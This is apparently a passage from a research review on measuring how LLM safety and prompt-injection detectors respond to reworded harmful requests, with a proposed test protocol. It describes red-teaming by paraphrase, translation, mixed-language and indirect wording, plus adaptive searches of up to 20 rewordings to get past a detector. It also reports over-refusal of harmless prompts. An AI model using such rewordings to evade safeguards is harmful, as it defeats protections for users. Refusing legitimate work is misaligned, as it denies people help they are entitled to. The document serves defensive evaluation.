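In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a harmful request keeps its intent when reworded. They made four new versions of each of 370 requests: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A Claude model judged that 92% to 94% of the first three kinds kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Some of the indirect questions had become abstract enough that a chatbot could reasonably answer them.

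Paraphrases that lose their harmful intent can more than double a detector's apparent miss rate. Suppose a detector allows 28 of 100 indirect versions of harmful requests, and 18 of the 100 are no longer harmful. If the detector allowed all 18, it missed only 10 of the 82 that were still harmful, a miss rate of 12% instead of 28%. Checking only the versions the detector allowed would make the miss rate too low, because any harmless versions it blocked would still count as correct detections. Reviewers therefore need to check every version for harmful intent without knowing the detector's results.

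Zhou and colleagues measured how often five chatbots gave useful harmful content, and their results changed little when they removed reworded requests that had lost the harmful intent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that succeeded in at least one version fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and for two other chatbots it did not change. However, the same Claude model judged both the intent and the replies, so a single error could affect both judgements. One person checked 185 of its judgements on replies and largely agreed with them, but no one did the same for its judgements on intent. Zhou and colleagues also note that no standard benchmark exists for testing whether reworded harmful requests keep their intent.

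Chang and colleagues' test probably had a greater risk of changing the request, because it could reword the same prompt up to 20 times. If each round had a 98% chance of preserving the request, about 67% of prompts would still make the same request after 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent did what the attacker wanted, so a rewording that lost the request could not count as a success. But when an attack failed, their measure could not show whether the detector had caught the rewording or the rewording no longer worked as an instruction.

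### One wording and the average wording

Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that tests with only one wording per request miss some requests that would succeed in another wording. Rewording changed the average results little, and no kind of rewording was the most dangerous for all five chatbots, but different requests succeeded in different versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe replies to 15.1% of requests whether they were in the original wording, translated into Chinese or written in mixed language. Comparing only these averages would miss the effect of wording, because 20.5% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the five versions.

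For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was greater. The original wording was the most successful single version, at 14.9%, but 27.8% of requests succeeded in at least one version. Across the five chatbots, testing one wording found on average only 53% of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, and testing three found 85%. These percentages describe this set of versions, in which the same translation tool helped produce three of the four new ones. Testing other rewordings would probably have found more successes.

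Repeated attempts alone could produce more successes, so the team also sent each original prompt five times to two of the chatbots. The wording of the replies often changed, but none of the 370 requests that had first received a safe reply later received an unsafe one. The additional successes therefore came from rewording the requests. Rewording also caused errors on harmless requests. Of 250 that resemble dangerous ones, 6% to 18%, depending on the chatbot, received an answer in their original wording but a refusal in at least one new version.

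These results are for chatbots, but a detector's average can hide the same thing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translating users' instructions into Turkish changed 9.3% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, a guard for AI agents. For one long instruction, however, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps after translation, up from 12%. A user with that instruction would find the agent almost unusable, although the average suggests a modest problem. Reporting the share of requests with at least one error reveals such cases, but testers also need to state how many versions of each request they tried, because the share grows with that number.

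### What the harmless prompts and training data contain

A test of rewording needs harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of attacks. Shire and Kim trained detectors on prompt injections and ordinary prompts. Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on new prompts from the same sources. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test. At the same threshold, it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections about subjects such as security and system instructions, and 48% of 600 similar prompts that the team wrote.

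Shire and Kim found that even the best thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher left average false-alarm rates on the public prompts of 23% for DeBERTa and 24% for a TF-IDF classifier. One version of the DeBERTa detector gave 32% of all the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, so it misclassified them with high confidence. Additional training on harmless prompts with security vocabulary almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts the team had written, but the rate on the public ones stayed far above 10%. A detector can thus learn the style of one test set without learning to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

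Style may also have contributed to the original errors. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless prompt in the main training data, while about half of the injections came from public datasets. A detector could have learned to associate the model's style with harmlessness, which would make it more likely to flag text written by people. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because another fine-tuned detector flagged 1% or less of harmless medical and financial texts from outside collections. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of ordinary injections but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts, so vocabulary must account for much of the effect. None of these detectors uses a frozen embedding, so the exact rates may not apply to one that does.

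Text that appears in both training and test data causes the opposite error, making a detector look better than it is. To prevent this, Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase of a source prompt in the same part of the data, as Mishra and colleagues did. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measures the effect of repeated text in a harmless task, assigning purchases to categories. Averaged over four comparisons, classifiers using TF-IDF were 18.4 percentage points more accurate on text that had appeared in training than on new text. MiniLM embeddings helped with new wording, but the difference was still 14.9 points.

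Prompts from one collection share topics, style and labelling rules even when they have few words in common, so low word overlap between training and test sets is not enough to make a test independent. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports low word similarity between all its training and test sets, including those from the same collection. Yet its largest detector scored 87.5 on new prompts from the collection it had trained on, and 79.0 and 70.0 on two others. The ranking of detectors can also change from one test set to another. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), fine-tuned networks did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on a set of especially difficult prompts.

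### How many prompts a paraphrase set is worth

Paraphrases of the same seed prompt tend to get similar verdicts, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. The within-seed correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if versions of one seed are no more alike in outcome than versions of different seeds, and 1 if all versions of a seed always have the same outcome. For N prompts with m versions per seed, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

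N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 seeds, 20 paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5 between results for paraphrases of the same seed, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 190. If the detector catches 80% of the prompts, treating all 2,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 5.7. A three-point difference between two detectors tested on separate sets of this kind could easily be chance.

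Writing more paraphrases would barely help, because at this correlation 100 seeds can never provide more information than 200 independent prompts (100/0.5). Using 400 seeds with five paraphrases each also takes 2,000 prompts, but it provides as much information as about 667 independent ones and reduces the margin of error to 3.0 points. Many paraphrases per seed are useful only for finding each seed's worst case.

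Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 5.8% of prompts on average and to at least one of the five versions for 12.4% of requests. The second figure would have been about 26% if the outcomes for the five versions had been independent, and 5.8% if they had always been the same. A beta-binomial model, which gives each request its own probability of an unsafe reply, matches the observed 12.4% at a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives roughly 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2,000 paraphrases in the example would provide as much information as about 300 independent prompts at a correlation of 0.3, and about 130 at 0.75.

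Some published margins of error are probably too narrow because they treat related test items as independent. Mishra and colleagues' 1,412 surface and persuasion prompts come from at most 440 original requests, an average of at least 3.2 versions per request. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the prompts would provide about as much information as 670 independent ones, yet the team calculated its margins by resampling single prompts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did better by resampling whole records of an agent's work, but the 589 records share only 58 user instructions, and the instruction is the part they reworded. Resampling instructions would give a more accurate margin of error for the guards' performance on new instructions.

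### A test protocol

A tester could fill all four cells with 400 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The seeds should come from at least two collections that the detector's developers did not train on, and half of the harmless ones should contain words related to crime or security. With eight versions of each seed, the test would have 3,200 prompts.

| Version | Number per seed | Overlap with the seed | Request |
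|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | – | – |
| Change of spacing only | 1 | 1.0 | Same |
| Reordering | 2 | At least 0.9 | Same |
| Free paraphrase | 2 | At most 0.3 | Same |
| Near-copy with the opposite label | 1 | At least 0.8 | Different |
| Free paraphrase of that near-copy | 1 | At most 0.3 | Different |

People write some of the versions, and language models from two different companies write the others. The tester has people check the versions rather than using embeddings to select them. Two people who have not seen the detector's verdicts read each new version except the spacing change. They decide whether the same answer would satisfy both it and the seed, and whether the new version is harmful. A third person settles disagreements. This requires 4,800 judgements, or 80 hours at one minute each. The tester reports how many versions of each kind the readers rejected, because a high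 rejection rate for one kind suggests that the accepted versions of that kind may also have drifted from their seeds.

The tester then sets the threshold so that the detector flags 20 of 2,000 separate harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1%, and uses the same threshold for every version. The tester also runs the same test on a TF-IDF classifier and a classifier that uses only length and simple style features. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* recommends such comparisons, along with a threshold tested on new data. If the simple classifiers do as well as the embedding-based detector on one kind of version, that part of the test does not show that the embedding captures meaning.

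For each kind of version, the report gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of verdicts that changed in each direction, alongside the share that changed when only the spacing was altered. It also gives the share of seeds with at least one wrong verdict among the four rewordings that keep the meaning. The tester calculates margins of error by resampling seeds together with all their versions. With 200 harmful seeds, two free paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts on each pair, a detection rate of 80% would have a margin of about 4.8 points.

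A separate adaptive test uses 100 of the harmful seeds and allows up to 20 attempts per seed. People read every rewording that gets past the detector and count it as a miss only if it still makes the original request. If they reject it, the search continues until the attempts run out. The tester runs the same search on 100 harmless seeds, looking for a faithful rewording that the detector flags, and reports both error rates after one, five and 20 attempts.
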